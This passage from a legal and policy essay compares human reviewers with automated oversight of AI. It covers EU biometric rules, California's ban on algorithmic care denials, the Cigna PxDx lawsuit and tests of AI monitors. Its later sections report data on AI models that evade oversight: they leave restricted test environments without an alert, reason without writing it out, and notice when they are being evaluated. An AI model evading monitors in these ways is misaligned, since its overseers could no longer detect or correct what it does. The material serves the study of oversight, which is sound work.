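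The Act will apply to high-risk systems that were in use or on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. If the first unit of a type and model reached the market before that date, the provider may go on selling identical copies on the same terms. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

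A private lender that installed its scoring system in November 2027 and never significantly changed the system's design could therefore avoid Article 14 indefinitely. If the lender later added a monitor that decided the flagged cases, the addition might well be a significant change, which would require the lender to have human overseers for the whole system.

The Commission must issue guidelines on applying these articles, and the July amendments require it to cover Article 26 as well. So far it has concentrated on which systems are high-risk. Its draft on that question, which covers complex and agentic systems, was open for comment until 23 June 2026, according to the consultancy Management Solutions. In the draft, the Commission promises separate guidelines on the requirements. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have issued them.

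Those guidelines will not be binding either. The European Commission notes in its draft that only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively. A case about how few people can effectively oversee 50,000 decisions a day is unlikely to reach that court until some time after December 2027, so lenders will have to choose staffing levels before it rules.

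## Rules that name the person: biometric matches and refusals of medical care

Some laws are less open to interpretation than Article 14's general duty of effective oversight because they specify who must act before an AI system's output can harm somebody. EU law does this for systems that identify people by their faces or other bodily features, and California law does it for insurers' refusals to pay for medical care.

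### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14(5) of the AI Act requires two natural persons to verify a biometric match separately before anyone acts on it. The rule covers remote identification, in which a system typically compares many people with a database without their active involvement. The Act's preamble, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, excludes one-to-one verification, such as a phone checking that a face belongs to its owner.

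Suppose a football stadium lawfully uses cameras to look for banned supporters, and the system matches a man to a photograph on the list. Two trained stewards must each confirm the match before anybody stops him. If the stadium replaced one steward with a second AI, only one natural person would have confirmed the match. A court can interpret a vague word in the light of its purpose, but it could hardly find that one person meets a requirement for two.

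Recital 73 of the Act makes the rule easier to follow. The two people may work for the same organisation or for different ones, and one of them may be the person operating the system. Software can discard weak matches before anyone sees them, because the rule applies only when the deployer acts on an identification. It can also add a third check after the two people have finished theirs.

The second steward is useful because the rule requires the two to check each match "separately". Suppose the system produces 1,000 matches in a season, 100 of them wrong, and each steward mistakenly confirms one wrong match in ten. The first steward then lets 10 wrong matches through. If the second examines the images afresh and her mistakes are independent of his, she catches about 9 of those 10. If she sees his tick on the screen and follows it, all 10 get through. In practice, some lookalikes would probably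 fool both stewards, so even separate checks might let four or five through.

An AI could do better than the second steward. If it mistakenly confirmed only 2 percent of wrong matches, and its errors were unrelated to the first steward's, it would let through about one wrong match every five seasons (10 × 0.02 = 0.2 a season). The stadium would still break the law by replacing the second steward with it, because Article 14(5) specifies who must check matches, regardless of the error rate.

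The draft European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, has a clause on these systems. DIN's published contents list includes the headings "Technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs" and "Manual reviewer independence mechanisms", and others on the review interface, documentation and reviewers' competence. The drafters evidently thought that separate review needs some technical support. The headings do not show whether the second reviewer may see the first one's answer, or whether both may see the system's confidence score.

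Replacing a reviewer with software would also leave the records incomplete, because Article 12(3) of the Act requires these systems' logs to identify the natural persons who verified the results. CEN-CENELEC's companion draft on logging, *prEN 18229-1* (2026), has a clause headed "Natural persons involved in review".

### What the exception for police and borders removes

The exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum applies only if EU or national law treats the two-person requirement as disproportionate.

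In a country whose law has waived the requirement for a second reviewer, a police force might have one officer check each match and a second AI check it again. The force would still comply with Article 14(5) if it switched that AI off. Under a deeming rule, by contrast, it would comply only as long as the AI met the legislature's conditions.

The exception also leaves other human duties in place, which shows that the legislature was prepared to accept fewer than two people but not to replace them with a machine. The rest of Article 14 still requires that people can effectively oversee the system. Separate provisions of the Act forbid the police to make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on a remote biometric match.

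### Who may refuse medical care in California

American health insurers often decide whether a treatment is medically necessary before agreeing to pay for it, and software now does part of this work. According to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), 84 percent of 93 insurers surveyed in 16 states used AI or machine learning for some task.

Under California's Senate Bill 1120 of 2024, an insurer's AI, algorithm or other software tool "shall not deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity (AGORA, *California SB 1120*, 2024). Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide whether care is medically necessary. The professional must review and consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. An insurer that notifies the treating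 doctor of a refusal must give the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible.

Software may still collect records, compare a request with clinical guidelines, point out a missing test result and recommend an answer. It must use information about the individual patient, not only group data, and it must not discriminate. The insurer must periodically review the tool's performance and let state regulators inspect the tool.

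Software can probably approve care too. The prohibition covers refusals, delays and changes, and another part of the section implies that ordinary staff can approve care. But the bill also reserves any "determination of medical necessity" to professionals, and an approval could count as such a determination. Colorado's 2026 act avoids this doubt by expressly letting AI assist with "expedited approvals", according to the summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *HB26-1139* (2026).

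On this reading, California requires a person only for the outcome that hurts the person affected, much as the EU does for biometric matches. The stadium's software may discard a match by itself but needs a person before acting on one. Likewise, the insurer's software may approve care by itself but needs a person to refuse it. Wrongly approving a scan costs the insurer money, whereas wrongly refusing one may mean that a patient finds out too late that she has cancer.

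### Other states' wording

Arizona, Nebraska and Texas passed laws on refusals of care in 2025, which the American Medical Association summarises in an issue brief. *AI health insurance laws* (2026), from the trade organisation RISE, lists seven more states that passed laws in 2026. The laws differ in how much they require of the person who signs the refusal. The table below draws on these summaries and on National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) to show whether a doctor could comply by clicking to confirm the software's refusals without opening the files.

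| Rule on refusals | States | Could the doctor just click? |
|---|---|---|
| Only a licensed professional may refuse, after reviewing the patient's history and circumstances | California, Washington | No, because she has not reviewed them |
| The reviewer must exercise independent medical judgment and not rely solely on another source's recommendation | Arizona, Utah | No, because the software is her only source |
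| Software may not make a refusal "wholly or partly" | Texas | No, because the software made at least part of it |
| A clinical peer must take part in the review, and AI may not supersede her judgment | Georgia | Doubtful, since she has exercised no judgment |
| AI may not be the sole basis for a refusal | Nebraska, Iowa | Arguable, but the insurer would need to show some other basis |

Arizona's legislature started with a bill about AI, but the final text does not mention it. The text would apply equally to a medical director who copied a junior colleague's recommendations. This seems the better way to draft such a rule, because the patient has the same complaint whether the director copied an AI system or a colleague.

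Washington's law took effect in June 2026 and Iowa's in July, and the laws in Georgia, Utah and Colorado take effect on 1 January 2027. Washington also requires insurers to report the percentage of their refusals made with the help of AI, which may help regulators find insurers whose doctors seldom disagree with the software.

Many patients fall outside these laws. Most workers insured through their employer are in plans that the employer funds itself, and KFF explains that ERISA, the federal statute on employee benefits, would probably override state AI rules for those plans. ERISA requires a "full and fair" review of each claim, but the Labor Department has not yet explained what that means for AI. The remedies are also weak, and Monahan (2026), in *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials*, describes patients with such plans as having limited ability to obtain the coverage they are entitled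 to. A separate federal rule for private Medicare plans requires a health professional to review refusals based on medical necessity.

### Doctors who push the button

The leading case on token review by doctors predates SB 1120. In 2023 a group of patients sued the insurer Cigna over PxDx, an algorithm that compares the treatment on a claim with the diagnosis. They allege that it let Cigna's doctors reject claims in batches without opening the files, and that the doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That would total about 100 hours of review, whereas spending ten minutes on each claim would have taken 50,000 hours and required about 145 doctors working full time for the two months.

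Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) described the dispute over Cigna's PxDx algorithm as a question of whether an algorithm can provide the individual review that California law requires, or only a human can. Cigna argued that doctors had made the decisions, since they used the algorithm. It did not claim that PxDx was as good as a doctor.

Judge Dale Drozd rejected this argument in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). At that stage he had to assume the patients' allegations were true. Cigna's insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Drozd held that nobody could reasonably read this as allowing an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also found that the patients had adequately alleged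 a breach of California's older rule that only licensed professionals may refuse care. He wrote that, on the alleged facts, the doctors could not even oversee the algorithm in 1.2 seconds.

Drozd also held that ERISA's general override of state law did not block the claim under the California rule, because ERISA exempts state laws that regulate insurance. He reasoned that the rule regulates insurance because Californians can no longer buy a cheaper policy under which "anyone or anything besides a licensed health care professional" decides. The holding may help patients whose employers buy insurance, but not those in self-funded plans.

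Three of the patients, including the one the case is named after, could not pursue their claims about the algorithm. They had no evidence to rebut a Cigna medical officer's statement that every PxDx refusal came with a particular letter and that none of the three had received one. Patients can rarely prove how an insurer reached its decision, so disclosure rules matter almost as much as the rule on who decides.

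The case is still at an early stage. In their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, the parties asked for until March 2027 to finish their written arguments on whether the case can proceed as a class action. Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and the parties agreed to use technology-assisted review to search its documents.

Pressure from an employer can also make human review a formality. UnitedHealth faces a lawsuit over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how many days of rehabilitation an elderly patient should need. The insurance critic Wendell Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, reports that internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1 percent of the tool's estimate, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. Reviewers under that pressure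 could lack the authority to disagree with the tool even if they read every file.

In a similar case, the Labor Department accused a large claims administrator of automatically refusing claims in bulk without evaluating each one, KFF reports. The administrator settled and set up a fund to compensate patients. The allegations did not necessarily involve AI, which again suggests that the missing review matters legally, rather than the kind of software.

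### What the inventorship cases add

None of these courts had to decide whether a machine could itself be the required person, but courts in the United States and the United Kingdom have decided that question in patent law. Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, named his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor in patent applications for inventions that he said it had made by itself.

In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit ruled against Thaler. The Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", and the court held that this word ordinarily means a human being unless Congress indicates otherwise. Other parts of the Act supported this reading, since they require inventors to state what they believe and refer to an inventor as "himself or herself". Thaler argued that recognising AI inventors would encourage innovation, but the court would not let that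 policy argument override the text.

The British statute is less explicit, defining the inventor only as the "actual deviser" of the invention. The UK Supreme Court still held in *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023) that the deviser must be a natural person, because of the Act's rules on who may apply for and own a patent. It also rejected Thaler's argument that he was entitled to the patents because he owned the machine.

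Both judgments suggest how courts would treat a machine reviewer. Neither court questioned Thaler's claim that DABUS had made the inventions, so he lost even assuming the machine could invent. A stadium or an insurer that proved its software was an excellent reviewer would face the same difficulty. The phrase "natural persons" in Article 14(5) is plainer than the wording of either patent statute. Federal Medicaid rules require "an individual" with appropriate expertise to make any decision to refuse services. The rules do not mention AI, but an American court would probably read "individual" as the Federal Circuit did.

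However, the same definition, read literally, could have helped insurers in California. Under the state's older rule, "no individual" other than a licensed professional may refuse care. If an individual is always a human being, the rule stops unlicensed humans from refusing care but does not cover machines. Cigna did not make this argument, and Drozd read the rule as requiring a professional. SB 1120 now closes the gap by directly prohibiting software from refusing care.

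The comparison is weaker beyond the meaning of words. Patent law determines who receives a right, whereas a rule on reviewers protects other people from harm, so a court has more reason to consider the reviewer's purpose. The judgments also give no guidance on how much help a human may take from software. The Federal Circuit expressly did not decide whether inventions that people make with AI assistance can be patented, and the UK court noted that Thaler had never claimed to be the inventor himself, using DABUS as a tool. Both courts left legislatures to decide whether the law should change.

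### Reasons that do not depend on accuracy

Senator Josh Becker, who wrote SB 1120, argued that an algorithm does not fully understand a patient's history and can make wrong or biased decisions, according to a statement on the California Senate website. Better software could remove that objection. The president of the California Medical Association added that AI should never replace a doctor's "expertise and compassion". This is partly a different kind of reason, because a machine that never made a mistake could still lack compassion.

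It is clear what such a machine would be for a face match, because the man at gate 4 either is the banned supporter or is not. Medical necessity is less definite. Two good doctors can agree on every fact about a patient and still disagree about whether six more weeks of rehabilitation would help her enough to be necessary. Someone therefore has to choose the standard for judging whether a machine is accurate. A functionalist, who cares only whether the substitute does the job, would have doctors write the standard and let the machine apply it. That works for common cases, but someone would still have to decide whether the standard suits an unusual patient.

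Licensing gives a doctor a personal reason to resist when a manager wants faster refusals, since a medical board can end her career. A machine has no career to lose, but regulators can withdraw its authorisation, as the UK government will be able to do with automated vehicles. This would stop every copy at once, whereas taking away one doctor's licence doesn't stop colleagues who may work in the same way. In principle, the functionalist has the stronger argument. However, California lets regulators inspect review software without requiring anyone to license it, so at present they have no authorisation to withdraw.

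The case for personal responsibility is stronger. The insurer can pay compensation without a human reviewer, but a treating doctor who calls the number on a refusal notice wants to reach someone who made the decision, can explain it and can reconsider it. The functionalist could have those calls answered by a doctor with the power to reverse the machine's decision. This would preserve much of what the rule protects, provided that she looked at the case afresh. But it would not help patients whose doctors never called, and if the doctor answering calls had to answer for thousands of refusals she had never seen, she would be the "liability sponge" that Crootof and colleagues describe.

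Independence matters even with a perfect machine, because its owner can change it. Monahan describes coverage algorithms as trained on data optimised for cost containment and shielded by trade secrecy. Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, want insurers to vet and monitor their tools to avoid entrenching incentives to deny or delay treatment. A doctor can refuse an improper instruction, but she is often on the insurer's payroll, and the allegations against Cigna suggest that a licence does not always make her independent. With a machine, an outside body could hold the software and approve every update. Independence is probably the easiest of the four reasons for a machine to satisfy, since it depends mainly on who controls the reviewer.

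The argument from respect is the hardest to answer with better engineering. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson defended a version of it that deliberately does not rely on machines making errors. They argue that in a democracy, people who make decisions about others should be subject to such decisions themselves. The steward at gate 4 could one day be the person a camera picks out, and the insurer's doctor could need the scan, but a machine will never be in either position, however accurate it is.

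A functionalist can reply that a wrongly refused patient would rather have the scan than a human refusal, and that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on her file shows her no respect. This is a good objection to token review, but it does not defeat the argument for requiring a human, because a legislature can also require the conduct that makes human review respectful. California partly does this by requiring the professional to consider the patient's own circumstances and be reachable by telephone, although the insurer has to give the number only to the patient's doctor.

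## AI systems that approve and monitor other AI systems: how well they do it

The case for replacing a human reviewer with software depends partly on how well the software does the job. Some of the most detailed public evidence comes from programming. Anthropic, a US company, sells Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs software on a user's computer. By default, the agent used to ask the user for permission before running a command or changing a file. In August 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for most subscribers. In this mode, an AI model called a classifier allows or blocks actions in the user's place.

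The user has changed from what Baum and Laux call a gate to what they call a switch, because the agent now continues unless she interrupts it. Writing software is not ordinarily a high-risk use under the AI Act, so Anthropic did not have to show that a classifier counts as human oversight. The case is therefore evidence of how well a classifier performs as a substitute, but it doesn't show whether a court would accept one.

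### What the classifier checks

Many actions never reach the classifier. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent may read files and edit files in the user's project without a check, because reading changes nothing and the user can review edits afterwards. The classifier approves or blocks actions that could do more damage, such as running commands, contacting websites or changing files elsewhere.

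The classifier applies more than twenty rules, including rules against destroying data, sending confidential information outside the organisation, weakening security and skipping a required review. It also checks whether the user authorised the action. If a user asks the agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of the code, the classifier should stop the agent from deleting branches on a shared server, because the user may have meant only their own copies.

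The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they cannot lead the classifier to a bad decision. A bank employee has no such protection when a scoring system shows her a persuasive but wrong reason for refusing a loan.

The check has two stages. A quick filter errs on the side of blocking, and a slower stage reasons about whatever the filter flagged. When the check blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the decision goes back to the user.

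### Misses and false alarms

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions.

| Test set | Number of actions | What the figures count | Quick filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use by Anthropic's staff | 10,000 | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send confidential data outside | 1,000 | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

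The slower stage reduced false alarms from about 850 to about 40 per 10,000 harmless actions, but it let through more than twice as many dangerous ones. Anthropic accepted the additional misses because a tool that blocked one harmless action in twelve would be tiresome to use.

The 17 percent figure is based on about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 percent. The 52 actions were ones that an employee had refused or that somebody had flagged afterwards, so the set excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which the classifier may be worse at catching. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

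Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives newer figures. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier with artificial attacks, and Anthropic strengthened it in response. The miss rate on these attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent. These figures can't be compared with the earlier 17 percent because the test sets were different. Anthropic also warns against treating 7 percent as the miss rate in ordinary use.

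Another company, Trajectory Labs, tried to hijack the agent by hiding malicious instructions in material that it read. None of 720 attempts succeeded in auto mode. But only 0.09 percent of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no permission checks, so the result in auto mode is probably due mostly to the agent rather than the classifier.

Anthropic wrote in its earlier account of auto mode that the classifier is not a drop-in replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and in August it still advised users to review changes to such infrastructure themselves.

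### How the human reviewers compared

Users approved 93 percent of permission requests according to Anthropic's earlier account, and 97 percent according to the August one. A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless and an attentive user would approve nearly all of them. Testing whether users catch dangerous requests requires knowing which requests are dangerous.

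Anthropic commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. At one point the text of a permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. A classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The classifier's block rate did not change with the length of the session.

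The study has weaknesses. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than real users. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused, which matters because a reviewer who refused everything would have caught every dangerous command. Excessive refusal is unlikely to explain the classifier's score, since its false-alarm rate was low in the earlier tests, but a full comparison would report missed dangerous commands and refused harmless ones for both reviewers.

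Data from real use show a difference in the same direction as the experiment. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. The AI model that graded the harm may also have missed the same things as the classifier.

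### Approval fatigue and automation bias

The testers' decline over a session is an example of approval fatigue, in which people who receive many requests stop paying attention to what they approve. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a modelling paper, illustrates this with one system that sends a person five actions a day to review and another that sends five hundred. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the second system's reviewer is ready to click "approve" on anything. Unnecessary alerts use up attention that the reviewer will later need for a dangerous action, so the bank would not necessarily make its lending safer by telling its monitor to flag more files.

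Some people stop reviewing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents that work with users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the approval request showed a command without explaining its effect on the files, so even an alert user might not have understood it. A clearer screen might help those users.

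Past approvals are also a poor guide to what people want. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may come from fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. A company that automated whatever its staff always approved could permanently authorize actions they had approved without paying attention.

But fewer approvals don't necessarily mean less oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic suggesting that experienced users let an agent take more actions without approval but also interrupt it more often. They may be saving their attention for when something looks wrong.

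Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, can affect even a rested reviewer with plenty of time. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 percent of the errors they made with AI assistance. Because this figure is a share of those errors, the clinicians may still have made fewer errors overall with the AI than without it.

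### An experiment on AI-assisted approval

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compares AI-assisted oversight with two other arrangements. The study's 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks participants had set. The other 7 went further than those tasks required, for example by reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

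One group had to approve or block every action, and blocked 59.6 percent of those that went too far. For a second group, an AI model approved 8 harmless actions and passed the other 10 to the person, including all 7 that went too far, but people blocked only 53.9 percent of the actions that went too far. A third group wrote rules in advance, such as "never spend money" or "ask me before deleting something". They blocked 97 of the 245 actions that went too far, or 40 percent. The rate was low mostly because people chose "ask me" and then said yes.

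These participants did much better than Anthropic's testers, probably because each request described the action in plain language and there were only 18 actions. Some approvals may also have been deliberate. In every group, most participants who were asked let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which goes beyond the task but poses little danger. Still, the study shows that good alerts do not guarantee good oversight when a person makes the final decision. It also shows that people are poor judges of their own control, since all three groups reported a high level of it.

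### Green's critique and the difficulty of testing people

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argued that lawmakers had adopted these policies without evidence that they work. He wrote that the policies rest on "an uninterrogated assumption: that people are able to effectively oversee algorithmic decision-making" (quoted in Wilson, Swana and colleagues, *Humanwashing*, 2026). He also thought the policies were harmful because an agency can adopt a flawed algorithm and avoid responsibility for the results by pointing to the human reviewer. Green wanted agencies to show evidence that their proposed form of oversight works before relying on it.

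Later research partly supports him. Wilson and colleagues report a review by Vaccaro and others of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, but when the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the results worse. If this holds more widely, human reviewers will become less useful for catching errors as AI improves. But a combination that does worse than the AI alone may still do better than the person alone, so the review does not justify returning to purely human decisions.

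Green's argument shows that a company cannot assume its human reviewers are effective. It does not establish that software should replace them, and a company that relies on a monitor also needs evidence that the monitor is effective.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) explains why that evidence is hard to collect for human reviewers. A regulator can use a checklist to check whether the reviewer has been trained and whether there is a stop button. This is quick and easy, but a reviewer who never catches an error could pass. Or the regulator can require an experiment that counts how many errors reviewers catch. This measures how effective the oversight is, but it takes time and expertise, and the results may not apply to another workplace or to a new version of the system.

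Suppose the bank wants to know whether its reviewers catch 80 or 90 percent of errors. Reliably distinguishing two groups with those rates requires about 200 planted errors in each group. If only one file in a hundred contains an error, so that the test resembles normal work, each group has to read 20,000 files. At ten minutes a file, that is more than 3,300 hours per group. The monitor could process the same files far faster, and the bank could repeat the test after every update. Automated oversight is therefore easier to test, which is an advantage even where the monitor is no more accurate than the reviewers.

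Some errors have no agreed answer to test against. Langer and colleagues point out that fairness has several definitions that a system cannot satisfy all at once, and Baum and Laux make a similar point about deciding what is "safe enough". Without concrete standards, a company can justify almost any arrangement after the fact. The dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment were easy to score because nobody would dispute that they were dangerous, but it is seldom as clear whether a loan was wrongly refused.

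### When the monitor makes the same mistakes

Tests can also overstate how well a monitor works. Suppose the bank's scoring system gets 1 percent of its 10,000 daily applications wrong, which is 100 errors. If the monitor misses 10 percent of them, as it did in tests, 10 errors a day go undetected, or 0.1 percent of all applications. But if the monitor has the same blind spots as the scoring system, for instance because both learned from the same incomplete records, it will miss more of the errors the scoring system actually makes. If it misses 60 percent, 60 errors a day go undetected, or 0.6 percent of applications.

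- Separate weaknesses: 1% × 10% = 0.1%
- Shared blind spots: 1% × 60% = 0.6%

If the bank tested the monitor with invented errors unlike those the scoring system makes, the monitor could catch 90 percent of errors in the test and only 40 percent in use, and the bank might not notice the difference.

A second monitor of the same kind would help little. If all such models missed the same 56 of the 100 errors, and the first monitor also missed about 4 of the other 44, a second might catch those 4 but would still miss the 56. A person who caught only 30 percent of errors, with mistakes independent of the monitor's, would catch about 18 of the 60 errors the first monitor missed. But she would have to read the thousands of files that the monitor had passed.

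Two studies from 2025 suggest that such correlated errors are common. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues measured how much language models' mistakes overlap beyond what chance would produce. Models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. More capable models also made more similar mistakes, so the overlap may grow as people come to depend more on AI overseers.

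In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models using two public leaderboards and a job-applicant screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Models with the same developer or architecture had more errors in common. But larger, more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers, so buying a monitor from another company may give less protection than expected.

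Neither study measured how many errors a working monitor misses. Kim's 60 percent is how often two models agree when both are wrong, not a miss rate like the 60 percent assumed in the bank example. A monitor may have different instructions and information from the system it checks, as Anthropic's classifier does, which may make their mistakes less similar. However, the classifier in Anthropic's first tests was itself a Claude model. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) write in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* that monitors, often built from a developer's own models, are now the main oversight of the agents that AI developers use internally.

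### Why monitoring may become harder

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests advanced models before release. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well others can tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported for AISI in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2026) that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

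One of these properties is that models write out their reasoning, which lets a monitor see a plan before the agent acts on it. Models now need to do this less. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra, a model from the US company OpenAI, could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, even when it did not write out its working. The limit for earlier models was problems that would take about 6 minutes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) likewise concludes that models' written reasoning will become less useful for monitoring them as they become more capable, although it calls its measures imperfect.

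AISI also tested a monitor that looked only at actions, by telling models to try to leave a restricted test environment and counting the attempts that succeeded without an alert. In the least protected environment, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded in 45 percent of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. A newer model, whose developer AISI did not name, succeeded in 32 percent. Because the models were told to try, these figures don't measure how often they would do this in ordinary use. The tested version of Mythos had its safeguards switched off but still refused in 64 percent of the test runs, and the 45 percent excludes those refusals. 凤凰网科技 reports that the monitor caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complex actions, and that AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign of the trend reversing by itself.

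Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96 percent of cases. If models do behave differently in tests, a monitor's good test results are weaker evidence of how well it will perform in real use.

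Another option is to monitor what happens inside the model. Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic studies the internal workings of its models, reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that some of the company's production monitors now use tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. The team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a main safeguard. But Lindsey also expects that reading outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems in future, which makes better internal monitoring more urgent.

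These findings matter less for the bank's present monitor than correlated error does, because a credit-scoring model does not plan a series of actions. They would matter a great deal if the bank replaced the model with an agent that handled the whole application in 40 steps.

### What a fair comparison has to measure

Anthropic's experimental results can be used to compare ways of dividing the work between the testers and the classifier. The testers refused 6 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, and the classifier blocked 800 that the testers approved. Of the 1,053 commands, 137 were therefore stopped by both and 110 by neither.

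| Arrangement | Dangerous commands that get through |
|---|---|
| The tester decides alone | 910 (86%) |
| The classifier decides alone | 116 (11%) |
| Either of them can block | 110 (10%) |
| The classifier raises an alert and the tester decides | 916 (87%) |

The last row assumes that an alert would not make the tester more careful. It probably would, although Yan's participants did not block more actions when an AI model had picked out the doubtful ones for them. Even so, "combined oversight" can be either the best or the worst arrangement in the table, depending on who makes the final decision. The most important fact for a study of combined oversight to report is therefore whether the person or the monitor makes that decision.

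Human and machine mistakes also overlap somewhat. Testers refused 15 percent of the commands that the classifier caught but only 5 percent of those it missed. Separate miss rates don't capture this overlap, so they cannot show how much protection a second reviewer adds. A comparison therefore has to give people, software and combinations of them the same cases and record which ones each misses.

The test cases should include real errors made by the overseen system as well as planted ones. Nobody knows about all the real errors, so the testers also need to examine a random sample of the cases that all the reviewers passed. AISI treats its monitor's count of cheating by AI models as a minimum because the monitor may have missed some.

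A comparison of automated and human oversight must count false alarms as well as misses, and weigh both by the harm they do. One missed fraud may cost a bank more than a hundred unnecessary phone calls, and a wrongly refused mortgage may harm the applicant more than either of those harms the bank. Reviewers can also turn good decisions into bad ones. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework from a seminar on human oversight, treats reducing the risks of human intervention as part of effective oversight.

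Workload also affects how well employees review files, so a test with 20 files in a quiet room is poor evidence of how they would handle their 200th file on a Friday afternoon. The monitor needs a new test whenever the bank updates it or the scoring system, because either update can change which errors the two systems share. Someone other than the bank or the monitor's developer should run at least some of these tests. monika_j and Hobbhahn propose that independent evaluators work inside AI companies to check, among other things, whether monitors cover every use and would detect serious misconduct.

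Finally, the comparison needs a suitable human benchmark. The classifier easily beats testers who click through requests, but Anthropic accepts that it may do worse than an engineer who reads each one carefully. UNCITRAL's drafters compared email with the paper documents people actually used, whereas the UK will compare automated vehicles with careful and competent drivers. The choice matters for human oversight because Article 14 requires people to be able to oversee a system effectively. Reviewers who catch one dangerous action in seven would hardly meet that standard, so a monitor that outperforms them may still fall short of it.

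## Proposals to let approved automated oversight count as compliance

Even if the bank's monitor matched attentive reviewers, its checks would have legal effect only if a law gave it to them. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) come close to proposing such a law in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a working paper from the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research organisation. They expect AI agents to take over much of the work of complying with AI rules, such as testing models, watching for security incidents and filing reports.

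In the Lawfare summary *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?*, two authors who usually disagree about how strictly to regulate AI present their main idea as a trade. Supporters of regulation would agree to wait, and opponents would commit now to rules that apply once AI has advanced further.

### Rules that wait for the tools

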